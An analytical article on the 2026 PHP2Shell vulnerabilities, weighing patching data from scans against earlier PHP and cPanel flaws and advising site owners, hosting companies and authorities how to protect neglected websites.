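Kerner (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell explained* on 27 October that the flaws had triggered mass patching worldwide. That is plausible after a week of government warnings and early action by large hosts. But mass patching can still leave most smaller sites unpatched, and measuring the patching rate requires counts of the same services on different dates.

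Modat's scan shows how operators handle routine updates. PHP issued new releases for all four supported branches on 24 September, but 26 days later only 14% of the services on those branches were visibly running the newest release. The share was about 25% on PHP 8.5 and 6.5% on PHP 8.2. The real share of patched services was higher because some of the others had backported fixes, and operators act faster in an emergency.

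The difference between the branches suggests that patching is fastest at the beginning. Operators who had moved to the newest branch also tended to install the newest release. Those who still haven't patched after the first few weeks are disproportionately people who rarely update anything, so fast patching in October is a poor guide to how many services will still be vulnerable a year later.

The Censys tracker is a better measure of patching than a comparison of two newspaper figures. It records services that ran an affected version in one scan and a fixed version in a later one. This captures real upgrades but misses most backports. It also can't show whether anyone checked an upgraded server for web shells, which is needed to judge whether sites stay compromised.

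### The case against alarm

Confirmed victims were few, and the data that CrowdSec published on 26 October showed no sign that a reliable attack was spreading. On 3 December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted, which also suggests that no visible wave of website takeovers followed in November, though it is weaker evidence against quiet intrusions.

A neglected site may still be protected if its host is competent. On shared hosting, where many customers' sites run on one machine, the host can update PHP for all of them without the owners doing anything. The 59 million WordPress sites are at one million addresses, so a single update can reach many sites.

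This argument doesn't work for every kind of hosting. In December 2018, the security company Rapid7 (2018) gave a similar warning about PHP versions losing support and found that 12 hosting organisations accounted for 33% of the exposure. Alibaba and Amazon together accounted for more than half of that share. They mainly rent out machines that customers set up themselves, and Rapid7 noted that hosts generally aren't responsible when customers maintain such servers badly. These few companies can warn many customers at once, but they may have no right to log in and update PHP for them.

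Filters are similarly limited, because even rules that are on by default, like Cloudflare's, protect only sites behind the filter. Abandoned sites probably have a filter less often than active businesses' sites do, unless their host supplies one.

Another reason not to single out PHP2Shell is that attackers already take over neglected websites by easier means. In its June study, Censys found more than 900 sites, mostly WordPress, on which someone calling themselves MR.GREEN had replaced the content with a boast. The campaign goes back to at least 2020. Censys doesn't know how the attacker gets in, but many of the sites had outdated software or careless settings. PHP2Shell gives attackers one more way into a site that an old plug-in and a weak password already leave exposed.

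That reduces the extra harm from PHP2Shell but doesn't remove it. The flaws would expose even an old site with good passwords and no plug-ins. And a criminal who could run one exploit against hundreds of thousands of PHP 7.4 servers would not have to look for a different weakness on each.

### What happened after earlier flaws

CVE-2024-4577 is the closest comparison among earlier flaws because it was also in PHP and allowed remote code execution without a login. It affected only certain configurations of PHP on Windows. Paganini (2024) reported it on 9 June 2024 in *PHP addressed critical RCE flaw potentially impacting millions of servers*. By March 2025, GreyNoise was warning that attackers were using it on a large scale, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical PHP Vulnerability Under Mass Exploitation*. On 11 March, nine months after the disclosure, Censys still found 19,439 potentially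 vulnerable instances.

Fewer than 20,000 servers were still exposed, far below the "millions" in the first headline, which is a reason to distrust early estimates of potential damage. But that was enough to keep attackers interested, and the risk was still serious long after most people had forgotten the flaw. The real number was probably higher, because Censys searched only for PHP 8.1 to 8.3 and left out the older branches, where neglected servers are most likely to be.

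The PHPUnit flaw dates from 2017, yet a VulnCheck article cited in the Censys study of June 2026 still ranks it among the most targeted vulnerabilities. Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell will very likely continue for years too, whether or not many of them work.

Events unfolded much faster in spring 2026 with a flaw in cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage customers' sites. Censys' *April 30 Advisory* (2026) says the maker released a fix on 28 April. Nine large operators, including GoDaddy and Bluehost, ran nearly half the exposed machines, so the speed of patching depended largely on them. webhosting.today (2026) links a fall in the counts over the following days to patching by the big providers. This supports the hope that hosting companies will protect site owners who do nothing.

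But the attackers were also fast. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* describes a surge in newly malicious machines on 1 May, about 80% of which were running cPanel or its companion product. Some attackers installed versions of the Mirai malware, and others encrypted files for ransom. By 4 May, 8,859 machines openly displayed encrypted files, and 7,135 of them were confirmed cPanel systems. Updating those machines on 5 May would have closed the hole but not recovered the files.

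The cPanel attacks became obvious within days because criminals had a dependable method and left visible damage. Nothing similar had happened with PHP2Shell by the end of October 2026, which makes ransomware attacks on thousands of websites very unlikely. Hidden web shells are harder to rule out. The earlier cases suggest that attackers will keep trying for many years and that some servers will stay unpatched for a long time. How many of those servers attackers take over depends on whether a reliable exploit for common old versions becomes available.

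### What the owner of an old site can do

The owner should first find out which PHP version the site uses and who is responsible for updating it. In *Check Your PHP Version*, David (2026) advises owners to check the version, update at once and plan a move away from any unsupported branch. nabbisen adds that companies with several systems should ask where they use PHP and which version handles visitors' requests. Owners can easily forget an old campaign page or test site on the same server.

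If the site runs PHP 8.1 or older, the owner can ask the host whether its build includes fixes for both October flaws and the seven that followed on 19 November. A clear yes with a date is better evidence than the version number. If the host can't answer, the owner should move the site to a supported branch, testing a copy first because old plug-ins and themes may stop working. Moving to the newest branch the site can run avoids having to repeat the work soon. PHP 8.2 would be a poor choice because its support ends in December.

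Old sites that only display information, such as the programme of a past conference, don't need PHP any more. Someone can save their pages as plain files and switch PHP off. The pages look the same to visitors, but forms and searches stop working. Switching PHP off removes PHP2Shell and any later PHP flaw from the site, and costs less than maintaining it for another ten years.

An owner who updated late should also check for signs of an intruder and change the passwords and keys stored on the server, just as the owner of an exposed firewall should. A backup from before mid-October is the safest to restore, but the owner must update PHP before putting the site back online. For a small site, rebuilding from clean copies of the software is often quicker and more reliable than looking for every file an intruder may have changed.

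### Who can act when there is no owner

The hosting company is usually in the best position to protect abandoned sites. On shared hosting, it can install a repaired build of the old PHP version, which protects these sites without changing how they work. If no such build exists, it can put a filter in front of all its customers' sites, move them to a newer PHP version or take the unattended ones offline. Upgrading a site or taking it offline may break something people still use, such as a club's archive, so the host should keep a copy and try to reach the owner first. But leaving a vulnerable site online can harm others, because attackers can use it to send spam or attack other machines.

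The provider of a rented server can warn the customer and, if its contract allows, disconnect a machine that is attacking others. Outside organisations can help the provider find those machines. Shadowserver, the nonprofit that counted hacked firewalls in 2024, also scans for vulnerable web servers and reports them to the responsible networks. In *CRITICAL*, the description of one of these reports, Shadowserver tells recipients to fix the flaw and to check the system and its network for signs of compromise. That is the right advice for PHP2Shell, but a warning achieves little if nobody reads it.

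Police can sometimes go further and remove web shells themselves. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed web shells from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. The FBI did not install the missing updates, so the owners still had to repair the servers. A similar operation against PHP2Shell would first need a known set of web shells to look for, and outside the firewall campaign nobody has published one.
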